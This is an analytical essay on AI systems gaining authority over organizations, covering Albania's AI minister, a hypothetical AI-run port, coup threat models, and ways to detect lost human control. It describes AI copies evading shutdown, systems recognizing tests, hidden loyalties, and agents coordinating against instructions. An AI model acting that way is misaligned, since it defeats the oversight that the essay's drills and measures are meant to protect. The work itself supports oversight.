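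Someone who objects to an official's decision can usually ask a court to review it. But *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that the rules on delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions remain tied to human officials, even where AI effectively decides. A judge would examine the reasons the official gave, which the AI system might also have written.

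### Diella, the minister in Albania

Albania started by giving an AI a title. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar. According to Dawn (2025), he promised to let it make all decisions on public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, and said this would make them completely free of corruption. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website and had helped issue 36,600 digital documents.

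A week later the government showed Diella addressing parliament on a large screen. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in Albania's constitution, which requires a minister to be a physical person. The government did not test this. A decree of 19 September made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual Ministry", according to Kayser-Bril in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, so the legal powers stayed with him.

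There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tenders. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still technically a chatbot in February 2026. By then it had won an award at a summit in Dubai, and the actor whose face and voice it uses was suing for €1 million. At a press conference that the Albanian Government later published, Rama described Diella's work on tenders entirely in the future tense. Experts had written 450 pages of specifications and the World Bank had raised no objection to them, but nobody had yet built the system.

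Meanwhile prosecutors were investigating the state agency that developed Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that they accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The contract to develop Diella was not among the tenders in question. Still, the case supports Kayser-Bril's early worry that officials who control a system outsiders cannot inspect could alter its code or training data to favour certain bidders and leave no trace. People would then be making decisions that appeared to come from AI, the reverse of what happens at the port. Rama responds that every step will be traceable and that anyone who objects can have the whole process reviewed by hand.

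In November 2026 Rama again said that work on the new system was ready to begin. The headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* included his promise that everything would pass through Diella. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into public purchasing by next autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

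The plan has changed since 2025. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every stage, but decision-making "will remain human". Diella is to collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. These tasks involve a lot of agenda control, so Diella could end up with more influence as the officials' assistant than it has ever had as a minister. A specification can rule out a firm before anyone votes, and an official will need time, expertise and some courage to reject a finished evaluation.

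## Where does the comparison with states fail?

Breakaway states have land and people, and exiled governments once had them. An AI-controlled port company has neither, and its AI systems probably run on computers that somebody else owns. Some lessons from states therefore don't apply to it, and a few may mislead.

### The port company as a would-be state

The hypothetical port company does badly on the four Montevideo criteria for statehood, though not equally badly on each.

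It has no permanent population, because its dockers, clerks and visiting crews all live somewhere else. In 1978 a German court held that Sealand, a wartime gun platform off the English coast whose occupier had declared it a principality, was not a state. One reason was that the few dozen people there guarded and maintained the platform but did not share a life as a community. Vatican City has a similar weakness. Most of its residents live there because of their jobs, and Morss (2015), in *The International Legal Status of the Vatican/Holy See Complex*, points out that none of them would become stateless by losing Vatican citizenship.

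The company also has no territory, since it occupies the quays under a contract and the host state keeps sovereignty over them. The quays' small size would not disqualify them as territory, because the Montevideo treaty sets no minimum area.

In *The Holy See*, Araujo (2022) calls government the most important criterion and says the other three follow from it. The port does better on this criterion, because ships go where its AI systems send them and no rival gives them different orders. But the host state still polices the quays, taxes the wages and hears the lawsuits.

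The company can sign contracts with governments but not treaties. Morss considers the capacity to deal with states a circular criterion for statehood, because a body has that capacity if states choose to deal with it. States also make agreements with charities and corporations without turning them into states.

| Criterion | The port company now | What a host state could add |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent population | Fails | A town to run, whose people would probably remain the host's citizens |
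| Defined territory | Fails | Sovereignty over the quays |
| Government | Meets in part, over one function | Powers to police, tax and judge |
| Relations with states | Meets in part, through contracts | Permission to negotiate with foreign governments |

Italy made a grant of this kind in 1929, when it agreed to treat Vatican City, which covers less than half a square kilometre, as independent. Morss doubts that this created a state and compares Vatican City with the Bantustans, the enclaves inside South Africa that the apartheid government called independent. A zone that a host state set aside for an AI-run company would invite the same comparison.

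A strong host state would have little reason to grant an AI-controlled organization any such authority. A weak or indebted one would be more likely to do so. The East India Company, for example, got the revenues of Bengal from a Mughal emperor who could not refuse.

Failing to meet the criteria for statehood would have little effect on the port, because it needs acceptance only from banks, shippers and customs officers. Morss notes that no international body uses these criteria to admit new states.

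### Standing without territory

Some bodies have long had international standing with little or no land. The Holy See, meaning the pope and the central offices of the Catholic Church, lost the last of its Italian territory in September 1870 and had none until 1929. Most foreign envoys stayed anyway. Margittay-Mészáros's *Questions Concerning the International Status of the Holy See* lists agreements the Holy See made with Switzerland in 1884, Portugal in 1886 and Colombia in 1887. Foreign governments had 27 missions at the Vatican by 1922.

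Italy's Law of Guarantees of 1871 declared the pope's person inviolable and recognized his right to send and receive envoys. It was an ordinary Italian statute, so Italy could have repealed it alone, and the popes refused both the law and the money that came with it.

Scholars disagree about what the envoys show about the Holy See's legal status. Margittay-Mészáros argues that the Holy See's legal personality never depended on territory, because it had always conducted diplomacy itself, even when the popes ruled a state. Morss answers arguments like this by saying that no rule obliged governments to send envoys to the pope. He regards the practice as courtesy on their side and religious outreach on the pope's. The Holy See also took no part in the Hague peace conference of 1899, and Italy objected to the Holy See joining the League of Nations.

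The envoys did recognize the pope in the wide sense that applies to organizations, because their governments treated him as entitled to speak for his church. Morss's argument still matters, because a government can withdraw a courtesy more easily than it can get out of an obligation.

The Order of Malta, a Catholic order that began by caring for pilgrims in Jerusalem, ruled Rhodes and later Malta until Napoleon took Malta in 1798. It is now based in Rome. Its *Government* page lists diplomatic relations with 114 countries, as well as its own courts and passports. According to Wilson's *The Sovereign Order of Malta* (2024), the Order's two main buildings in Rome have much the same protection as embassies but are not sovereign territory. Wilson, writing for one of the Order's embassies, traces its sovereignty to the independence that medieval popes gave it so that it could look after the sick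 and wounded.

A group of Geneva citizens founded the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1863. It is still a private association under Swiss law, and it has never governed any territory. But the Geneva Conventions of 1949 give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war, and it has been an observer at the UN since 1990.

These cases suggest that a body can do without territory and population if it doesn't need all the rights of a state. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 1949. As *Subjects and Actors* (Engström, Green and colleagues) recounts, the court held that the UN was a legal person but did not have the same rights as a state, and that its rights depended on "the needs of the community".

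An AI-run body lacks most of the advantages that the Holy See, the Order of Malta and the Red Cross had. The first two had dealt with other governments for centuries before they lost their land, so those governments only had to continue. The Holy See also had millions of followers abroad, whose rulers had reason to maintain relations with the pope. The Red Cross had no such history, but warring states needed someone neutral to visit their prisoners, which they could not easily do themselves. The port company provides berths, which any competent operator could do.

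All three also act through people. A government can expel a papal envoy or persuade a Red Cross delegate, and it knows whom to blame if either lies.

The Red Cross is probably the closest model for an AI-run body. Two hostile states might each trust an AI system over the other's inspectors to monitor a ceasefire, and they could write its role into a treaty. This is speculation, and the system would still need people to maintain it and give it access to the front line.

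### Could states give an AI system that standing?

Only states can make an AI system a legal person in international law, by treaty or by custom, according to Talimonchik's *Prospects for the Recognition of the International Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In one route she describes, individual states could give AI systems the rights of a legal entity in their own law, and a custom might gradually develop from this. In the other, states could reach a consensus in a body such as UNESCO and then write it into their own laws. She thinks the question of legal personality arises only for autonomous, general AI.

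States have barely started on the first route, and even Delaware's draft would make only the company a legal person. Talimonchik thinks that even ordinary companies are not subjects of international law and merely use rights that states have created.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that would refuse instructions violating a chosen treaty, but it rejects international legal personality for these agents. It reviews the non-state bodies that have gained some international standing and finds that all of them ultimately consist of people. International law generally denies personality even to corporations, which also consist of people, so the case for AI is weaker.

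The article also argues that giving an agent legal personality would be harmful, because the state that deployed it could more easily deny responsibility for a breach of the treaty. The article proposes treating the agent's acts as the state's own instead. Some lawyers think current law rules this out, because the official commentary on state responsibility requires an act of state to involve "some action or omission by a human being". The article interprets "some" broadly, so that the involvement of a person who configures or deploys the agent could be enough.

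### Hosting and copying

A regime that controls a country usually has its own police, taxes and food supply, so outsiders can isolate it but cannot shut it down. Somaliland, for example, survived more than thirty years of diplomatic isolation. The port's AI systems need chips, electricity and space in a data centre, and they may stop the same day if the firm that hosts them ends its contract. That gives the firm a kind of control over them that no foreign government ever had over the Taliban.

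The owner can weaken this hold by using several hosts. Suppose each host has an 80% chance of complying when a regulator asks it to shut the systems down. If there are three hosts and any one of them could run the port alone, the regulator needs all three to comply. If they decide independently, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

The kind of switch also matters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends hard-coded remote off-switches for autonomous weapons, which would work even if the AI had not learned to behave as its designers intended. At the port, cutting the power would meet that standard, unlike an instruction asking the systems to stop.

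An AI-run organization is harder to close because the AI running it can be copied. Deleting the copy that runs a port, for example, would not affect any others. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that surpassed human experts, if it used computing power as efficiently as the brain.

But a copy in another country would not have the port's contract, its bank account or the obedience of its captains. Unlike an exiled government, which keeps its title after losing control, the copy would have only its skill at planning berths. It could still regain control if nobody else had that skill, because the port's next operator might install the same system the following morning, and its decisions would continue under a new owner.

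Investigators can also run a copy of the AI system in isolation, give it a thousand invented situations and see what it decides, which they could never do with a deposed general. The results would be useful evidence but not proof, because a capable system might notice that it was being tested.

### Staff who can refuse

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a force of right-wing soldiers seized Berlin, and the elected government fled. But senior officials would not carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers went on a general strike. He gave up after four days, unable to run the country without its civil servants.

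Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power among many people who might refuse. Established democracies seldom have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed one leader, that leader would not have to persuade anybody. The leader might not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest from intervening.

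This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which to obey when the two conflict. The robots then follow some illegal orders.

In April 2025, Forethought wrote about AI systems far more capable than those of the time, including robots that could fully replace soldiers. It focused mainly on people who use AI to seize power. The argument about refusal applies equally if no person is giving the orders, and clerical work can be automated without robots.

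But the comparison with Kapp is less worrying for a port than for a state. A state employs most of the people whose refusal could stop it, whereas the port relies heavily on outsiders, including ships' captains, bank staff and customs officers. The port cannot replace these outsiders with its own software, so they would keep their power to refuse unless their employers automated too.

AI systems might also refuse some orders. Forethought wants developers to train them to follow the law and to reject orders that would help a coup. Such a system could be harder to bribe or frighten than a clerk. But copies of one system would probably all refuse or all obey, whereas the thousands of people Kapp faced each decided for themselves.

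### Many organizations, one model

The same problem arises between organizations. Suppose the port, the supplier and the bank must each check a payment from the port before it goes through, and each misses one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad payment in a thousand gets past all three. If all three use the same AI model for their checks and miss the same payments, one in ten gets through.

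Shared models would also change how acceptance spreads. Each government decides for itself whether to recognize a state, which is one reason Israel could recognize Somaliland without other states following. If most of the port's counterparties use the same model to decide which instructions to honour, they might all start accepting unsigned orders at once, and all stop after an update to the model. The model's developer could then have more influence over whether the port is accepted than any single government has over whether a new state is.

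Forethought recommends that armed forces buy autonomous systems from more than one provider, but warns that this won't be enough if every provider builds on AI from the same project. A hidden loyalty or security flaw in that project's AI could affect all of them.

### Whose authority is it?

Many people would object that an AI system never has authority of its own. A driver who stops at a red light is obeying the highway authority, not the light. On this view, the captains are likewise obeying the company's owners, because someone paid for the port's systems, chose their goals and can replace them. The only real question is then which people the systems serve.

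This view fits the law, which attributes what an AI system does to the people or companies behind it, and it stops owners from blaming their software. It also directs attention to the danger that most concerns Forethought, a leader whose AI workforce obeys nobody else. But the authority may not belong to the obvious owner. Forethought describes systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, such as an executive at the company that built them. A port's shareholders could then wrongly believe that its AI systems acted on their authority.

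The objection that the systems' authority is only delegated by the owners is weakest where the owners cannot get a different decision. The port's directors, for example, could not change the unloading order without closing the port. Owners in that position have only a veto, and they would lose their business by using it, so the systems' authority is no longer just delegated. In most organizations that use AI in 2026, the owners can probably still get a different decision, so the objection holds there.

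It also seems right about the best-known attempt at an AI-governed community. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025) reported that the British AI start-up Sensay had bought an island in the Philippines, which was "now governed entirely by AI". The government was a council of chatbots modelled on historical figures, including Winston Churchill, Marcus Aurelius and Nelson Mandela.

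The island's AI government had little to govern. In *He declared a new country governed by AI*, a CNN report of May 2026, McBride found that the island's only resident was a groundskeeper. Sensay's founder, Dan Thomson, now spoke of a lease and development rights, but he did not respond to a request to confirm the documents. No country has recognized the island. Thomson said that about 12,000 people had registered an interest in becoming residents. Most of them would take part online, and the island has room for about 30 villas.

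Residents are supposed to submit proposals, which the chatbots debate and vote on. People then have to carry out the decisions, and Thomson admitted it was difficult to find someone impartial who would follow every one exactly. So although the council has a constitution, it lacks the effective control that the port's systems have without one.

Alondra Nelson, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told CNN that it was contradictory for a single founder and a single company to set up something they called democratic. Thomson answered that residents could nominate replacements for the council and vote on them. But his company created the council and its rules, and apparently nothing prevents the company from changing either.

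Thomson expects the council to need less human help once it has bank cards and cryptocurrency wallets and can hire its own contractors. People already depend on the decisions of the port's systems, and the council would gain a little of that position because its contractors would depend on it for their pay. The contractors would have less reason to ask Thomson for instructions, unless he could still take the money out of the council's wallet.

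## What would the warning signs be?

An AI-controlled company's documents may look like any other company's, so the warning signs have to come from how the people around it behave. Moon and Boudreaux proposed counting which groups can settle a matter, but they note that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the loss of human decision-making.

The table lists nine possible signs, roughly from early to late. The order is an untested inference from how unrecognized governments gained standing and how companies have adopted AI, and a real organization might skip some signs or show them in a different order.

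| Sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People rarely reverse the AI's decisions | Share of its bad decisions that people catch and change | It makes few bad decisions |
| Nobody could do the work without it | How much staff get done in a drill with the system off | Most modern work needs computers |
| Outsiders take requests and complaints to the AI | How often appeals to a manager succeed, compared with appeals to the system | The system answers faster |
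| Standing arrangements replace one-off dealings | Number of permanent links and self-renewing contracts, and the notice needed to end them | Long contracts are cheaper |
| Other bodies treat its certificates and records as settled | How often they still make their own checks | The records have been reliable |
| Officials cite its decision as reason enough | Share of written decisions that give any other reason | It is shorthand for reasons on file |
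| People choose to take disputes to it | Number of cases that could have gone to court, and how often the losers comply | It is quick and cheap |
| People make payments to it that work like taxes | Who sets the rate, and whether payers can refuse or go elsewhere | Ports have always charged dues |
| Staff delay or ignore human orders | Time taken to carry out a director's order, compared with the system's | The order was unsafe, illegal or unclear |

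### How often people step in

The best figures come from companies that build AI, because they use it heavily and have started to publish numbers. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, so AI handled about one in eight alone. But this isn't a reversal rate. The figure might count a person who sets a task and accepts the first result as having steered it, and it might count a trivial fix as much as a change to a safety check.

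The share of code that AI writes is a worse guide to who is in control. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that Google's share has risen from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review what the AI produces. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The DeepMind figure suggests that AI can write most of a company's code while people still direct most of the work.

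Without human help, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They are good at monitoring training runs but fail about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. People there appear to have kept the largest decisions, but they increasingly base them on experiments that agents ran, which gives the agents some influence over what the choices look like.

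Even a true reversal rate can mislead. Suppose the AI systems at two ports each make 1,000 berth assignments a month, and the planners at each port reverse nine bad ones. If ten assignments were bad at the first port and 100 at the second, the first port's planners caught 90% of the bad assignments and the second's caught 9%. Both ports have a reversal rate of 0.9%, but only the first has planners who can reliably spot a mistake. A port could test its planners by planting a few bad assignments and counting how many they catch, as long as someone corrects the rest before a ship arrives.

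A drop in the time people spend on each review may give an earlier warning. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in the office of Google's chief technology officer, writes that the bottleneck in her team's work has moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. She describes facing an enormous set of proposed changes after days of work on a single feature. If the volume of changes keeps growing and the number of reviewers doesn't, reviewers will have to read less of it or delay the work. A manager under pressure to deliver will probably prefer that they read less.

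### Doing without the system

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep expertise and institutional knowledge. The hypothetical port could switch off its berthing system for one quiet day each quarter and count how many ships the staff can berth. If the staff berthed 30 ships in the first drill and six two years later, the directors would be losing the ability to choose an alternative to the system.

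The drill should test whether people can still make the choices, so the port should switch off only the system that makes them and let staff keep their ordinary computers. No bank could clear a day's payments with paper ledgers, but that does not mean its payment software runs the bank.

In AI research, AI still largely depends on people, rather than the reverse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test used only one technique as its benchmark, so it gives only a rough idea of how much AI research still needs people. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which is a good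 reason for the port to run a drill rather than ask the system how well people would cope without it.

### What outsiders do

No comparable figures seem to exist for how outsiders treat an organization's AI systems, so the signs in this area are inferences.

Complaints are probably the easiest sign to count. A shipping line may use the port's automated form simply to get a quick answer, but it is a warning if the form gets a berth changed in 30% of cases and a call to the harbour master does so in only 1%. The port should compare similar requests, since people may phone only about the hopeless ones.

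A customer might next connect its scheduling software permanently to the port's. As the Taliban's dealings progressed from meetings to standing commissions, they became harder to reverse, and a permanent data link could be similar. One useful measure is how long the customer would need to replace the link. A week suggests that the link is a convenience, while two years suggests that the customer would tolerate a lot before leaving.

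Other bodies may also stop checking the system's records. Customs officers who once opened one container in 50 might open one in 5,000 after several years without finding a discrepancy. That could be a sensible use of their time, but it becomes a warning sign if they no longer have the staff or the legal power to open a container and check its contents against the port's record.

An official's written reasons can show whether they made a decision or passed on the system's. If an official writes "Refused because the system rated the cargo high-risk" and can't explain the rating, the cargo's owner has nothing to dispute. Doctors also cite laboratory results without repeating the chemistry, but someone at the laboratory can usually explain the test. An auditor could pick 50 refusals and ask for the reasons behind them, and would learn most from the ones nobody could explain.

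Disputes that people voluntarily bring to the AI are stronger evidence than any of these. Suppose two shipping lines disagree about whose crew damaged a crane, and they ask the port's AI to decide even though their contracts let them go to court. They may just want to save on legal fees. But if the loser pays without a court order, and other firms bring disputes unrelated to the port, they are treating the AI as a judge, and its authority has spread beyond the job the port company gave it.

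### Payments and orders

A payment works like a tax if people have to make it whether or not they want anything in return. A port's berth fee is an ordinary price. If the port's AI charged every lorry in the district a levy, and set the rate and spent the money as it saw fit, the levy would be much closer to a tax, even if it were billed as a service charge. Many ports face little competition and charge compulsory dues under powers the state gave them, so a levy alone is weak evidence that the AI holds authority. A stronger warning sign would be that no person can lower the rate.

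The last sign is that people's orders stop having an effect. For example, the directors might tell staff to unload a ship carrying medicine first, but the system's schedule puts it ninth and the dockers follow the schedule. One such case could be a misunderstanding, or the system may have been right to refuse, since developers might have trained it to reject illegal orders. To tell these apart, the port would have to record each order, who received it, what happened and any reason given for refusing.

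In 2026, large groups of AI agents coordinated with one another without permission. This is evidence that AI systems can act together against their instructions, but not that the people around them accepted them as an authority. No organization is publicly known to have staff who routinely follow an AI system against the directors' orders.

### Would people hand decisions over willingly?

All these signs would be harder to interpret if people were giving up the decisions on purpose. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should do so.

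Axios started the argument on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once evidence shows they are safer.

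Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

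Anthropic's rivals had already spoken up for human control, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, although they don't always welcome it.

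Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to the case for autocracy, which he said might be faster, but speed would not justify giving up self-determination. He said the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

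Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. The criticism is fair, because a chief executive's support for human control is weak evidence that people in the company still catch the AI's mistakes. The same applies to Amodei's own assurances.

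His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but the port falls between the two. The AI systems handle the whole task of assigning berths, but their decisions also bind captains who did not choose the systems and may have no other harbour to go to. A passenger in a self-driving car, by contrast, can get out and take a bus. An AI system's task starts to resemble government when its decisions bind people who cannot refuse or go elsewhere, and when nobody they can appeal to can change the result.

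Polls offer limited help in predicting whether the public would accept this. In 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, IE University in Spain asked about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, and 51% of Europeans were in favour while 60% of Americans were against. In a more recent Reuters/Ipsos survey from 2026, cited by Castro, 57% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community, but someone might object to the noise and the electricity bills and still be happy for AI to process their planning application. People may also never face the choice a pollster gives them, just as nobody asked the captains at the port whether AI should assign berths.

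### False alarms

A lift would show several of the early signs, though nobody would say it governs office workers. It determines which floor to serve first, and passengers accept the order. Almost nobody overrules it, no one in the building could work it by hand, and complaints about it go through its button panel.

Drivers obey traffic lights even more strictly, sometimes stopping at empty junctions at night. But an engineer can change the timing, and a police officer can wave cars through a red light. The port's berthing system would be just as harmless if the directors could ask for ferries to have priority and see the schedule change the next morning.

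High activity figures can also cause false alarms. OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this number measures how long the agents run, not what they discover. It also doesn't measure who makes the decisions. Official titles can be equally misleading. Albania's AI minister, for example, has no known record of deciding tenders.

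### Missed alarms

Software engineering has changed greatly in a way that outsiders could easily miss. Gradient Institute's *AI in software engineering* traces the change from tools that completed a line of code, through chatbots that discussed a problem and tools that edited many files, to agents that do close to the whole job. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, introduced an agent in May 2025 that still returned its work as a proposal for a person to review. At every step somebody could truthfully say that a human was checking the result, even as the amount to check grew enormously.

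An alarm triggered only by sudden changes would miss a gradual decline. Suppose the port's planners catch 80% of planted errors, and the board will investigate if that share falls by more than a fifth from one quarter to the next. If it falls by a tenth of its previous value each quarter, the board never investigates, and after five years the planners catch only 0.8 × 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 10%. If the board compared each result with the first one instead, it would notice in the third quarter, when the total decline would exceed a fifth.

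The tests may also get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure. The port would have a related problem if its planners no longer knew enough to invent a convincing bad berth. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an interviewer that his biggest fear is that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People in that position could still count how often they overruled an AI system, but they would not know how often they should have.

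### The signs hardest to explain away

A warning sign is useful if it is common in AI-controlled organizations and rare in others. Suppose that 1,000 companies use AI for important work and that AI controls ten of them. At all ten, people rarely reverse the AI's decisions, but this is also true at 290 of the others, because their systems are accurate. A company where reversals are rare then has a 10 in 300 chance of being AI-controlled, or about 3%. Now suppose that staff repeatedly ignore directors' orders and follow the system's instead at six of the ten and at two of the others. A company with this sign has a 6 in 8 chance, or 75%. The numbers are invented, but ignored orders are probably the stronger sign in real companies too.

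Repeatedly ignored orders are therefore the hardest sign to explain away, especially if the orders were lawful and clear and nobody gave a reason for refusing. The next strongest sign is disputes that people voluntarily bring to the organization, if the disputes are unrelated to its business and the losers comply. Taxes whose rate no human controls would also be strong evidence. All of these signs would probably appear late, when switching the system off was already expensive. In the example, an inspector who waited for ignored orders would also miss four of the ten companies.

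Tests can make the early signs more informative. Planners may rarely reverse the system's berth assignments because the system is usually right, but that can't explain why they approve bad assignments planted as a test. If the staff also fail a drill in which they must work without the system, the directors have little power to get a different decision, whatever their titles.

The directors can also test whether their orders are obeyed before they need one to be. On a quiet Sunday, they could tell the staff to swap two ships' berths and see how long the swap takes. Harmless requests might get through when important ones would not, and a capable system might recognize a drill, so the directors should sometimes ask for a change that costs the port money.

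## Where can recognition be refused, and does refusal work?

If a bank, registry or government learns that an AI controls a company, it can refuse to deal with that company. Since the 1930s, governments have acted together to refuse recognition to unlawful regimes, sometimes with nearly every country taking part. These refusals usually kept a regime from gaining legal title to what it held, but seldom removed it from power.

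### The duty not to recognize

States are mostly free to recognize whom they like. The main exception is when a state grossly or systematically breaches a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that no state can opt out of, such as the ban on conquest. Article 41 of the rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission finished drafting in 2001, then bars other states from recognizing the resulting situation as lawful or helping to maintain it.

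According to the commission's commentary, the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, the duty not to recognize extends to acts that only imply recognition. A conqueror cannot cure the breach by recognizing what it created, and even the victim cannot waive the duty, because the breach concerns every state. The separate ban on helping covers assistance that implies no recognition. Governments may still accept everyday records such as birth certificates, as the Namibia ruling allowed.

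An AI-controlled company would rarely trigger Article 41. At the hypothetical port, nobody has conquered anything or broken a peremptory norm, so anyone who refused to deal with the port would do so by choice or under ordinary domestic law. The history of organized refusal is still useful because it shows what happens when many parties try to withhold acceptance together.

### Four attempts at organized refusal

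| | Refusal began | Main backer | Who recognized it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchukuo | 1932 | Japan | Japan, El Salvador, then mostly Japan's allies and their client governments | Soviet invasion, after 13 years |
| Rhodesia | 1965 | South Africa and, until the mid-1970s, Portugal | Nobody | War and a negotiated settlement, after 14 years |
| Northern Cyprus | 1983 | Turkey | Turkey | Still governing after 43 years |
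| Iraq's annexation of Kuwait | 1990 | None | Nobody but Iraq | A coalition army, within seven months |

Japan's army overran Manchuria, in north-east China, after an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway in September 1931. In January 1932 the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not "admit the legality of any situation de facto" that violated its treaty rights or China's independence. Japan set up the supposedly independent state of Manchukuo that March. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, declined to recognize Manchukuo in February 1933, and Japan left the League.

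*The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine*, by the State Department's own Office of the Historian, calls Stimson's policy "incredibly ineffectual." There was little support for economic sanctions during the Depression, so the policy did Japan little harm. Germany signed a trade agreement with Manchukuo in 1936 while insisting that this was not recognition. Britain kept consuls there who dealt with the local authorities, and even China opened postal and railway links. Germany and Italy recognized Manchukuo after becoming Japan's allies. But refusing recognition preserved China's legal claim, which probably made it easier to return Manchuria to China after Japan's defeat.

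Refusal was more complete in the case of Rhodesia, where Ian Smith declared independence in November 1965. The next day, the Security Council told states not to recognize or assist his government, and by 1968 it had banned nearly all trade with Rhodesia. Exports made up about 40% of Rhodesia's national income, and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, expected the rebellion to collapse "in a matter of weeks and not months". But Mlambo's *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance* finds that the economy thrived until at least 1974.

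The trade ban failed because so many people broke it. In 1973 Rhodesia exported goods worth an estimated $640 million, but other countries reported buying only $171 million worth. Most of the rest apparently reached world markets through South Africa and Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony. Traders used false certificates of origin, and Switzerland became their financial centre. Wilson had warned Smith about sanctions a month before the rebellion, so Smith's officials had time to set up dummy companies abroad and "tourist" offices that arranged illicit trade.

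The governments that had imposed the sanctions also failed to enforce them at home. Mlambo reports that of 593 companies accused before the UN's sanctions committee in 1978, 444 were British and 92 American. The committee could publicize offences but not punish them. South Africa and Portugal openly ignored the sanctions, but Britain and the United States opposed extending the sanctions to those two countries.

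Some scholars concluded from Rhodesia that sanctions do not work and may unite the target population behind its rulers. Mlambo replies that the sanctions were largely a sham, so Rhodesia cannot show what properly enforced sanctions would have done. He has the better evidence on enforcement, but this is only a partial defence of sanctions. If the countries best placed to enforce a ban also have the most trade to lose, cheating is normal. William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt took a more favourable view in a 1988 article, *When Sanctions Worked*.

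Northern Cyprus has been refused recognition the longest. Turkey invaded the north of the island in 1974, and Turkish Cypriot leaders declared independence in November 1983. The Security Council called the declaration legally invalid three days later, and the following May it condemned the exchange of ambassadors between Turkey and the new state. No other country has recognized it since. The UN agencies for post and civil aviation refuse to deal with it, so its letters and flights go through Turkey.

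In 2004 Turkish Cypriots voted for a UN plan to reunite the island and Greek Cypriots voted against it. Decades of isolation may have made the north more willing to settle, but the refusal to recognize the north may have given the south less reason to compromise, since nearly every country already accepted the south's government. The European Union then promised to reduce the north's isolation and began sending aid.

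### Why refusal leaks

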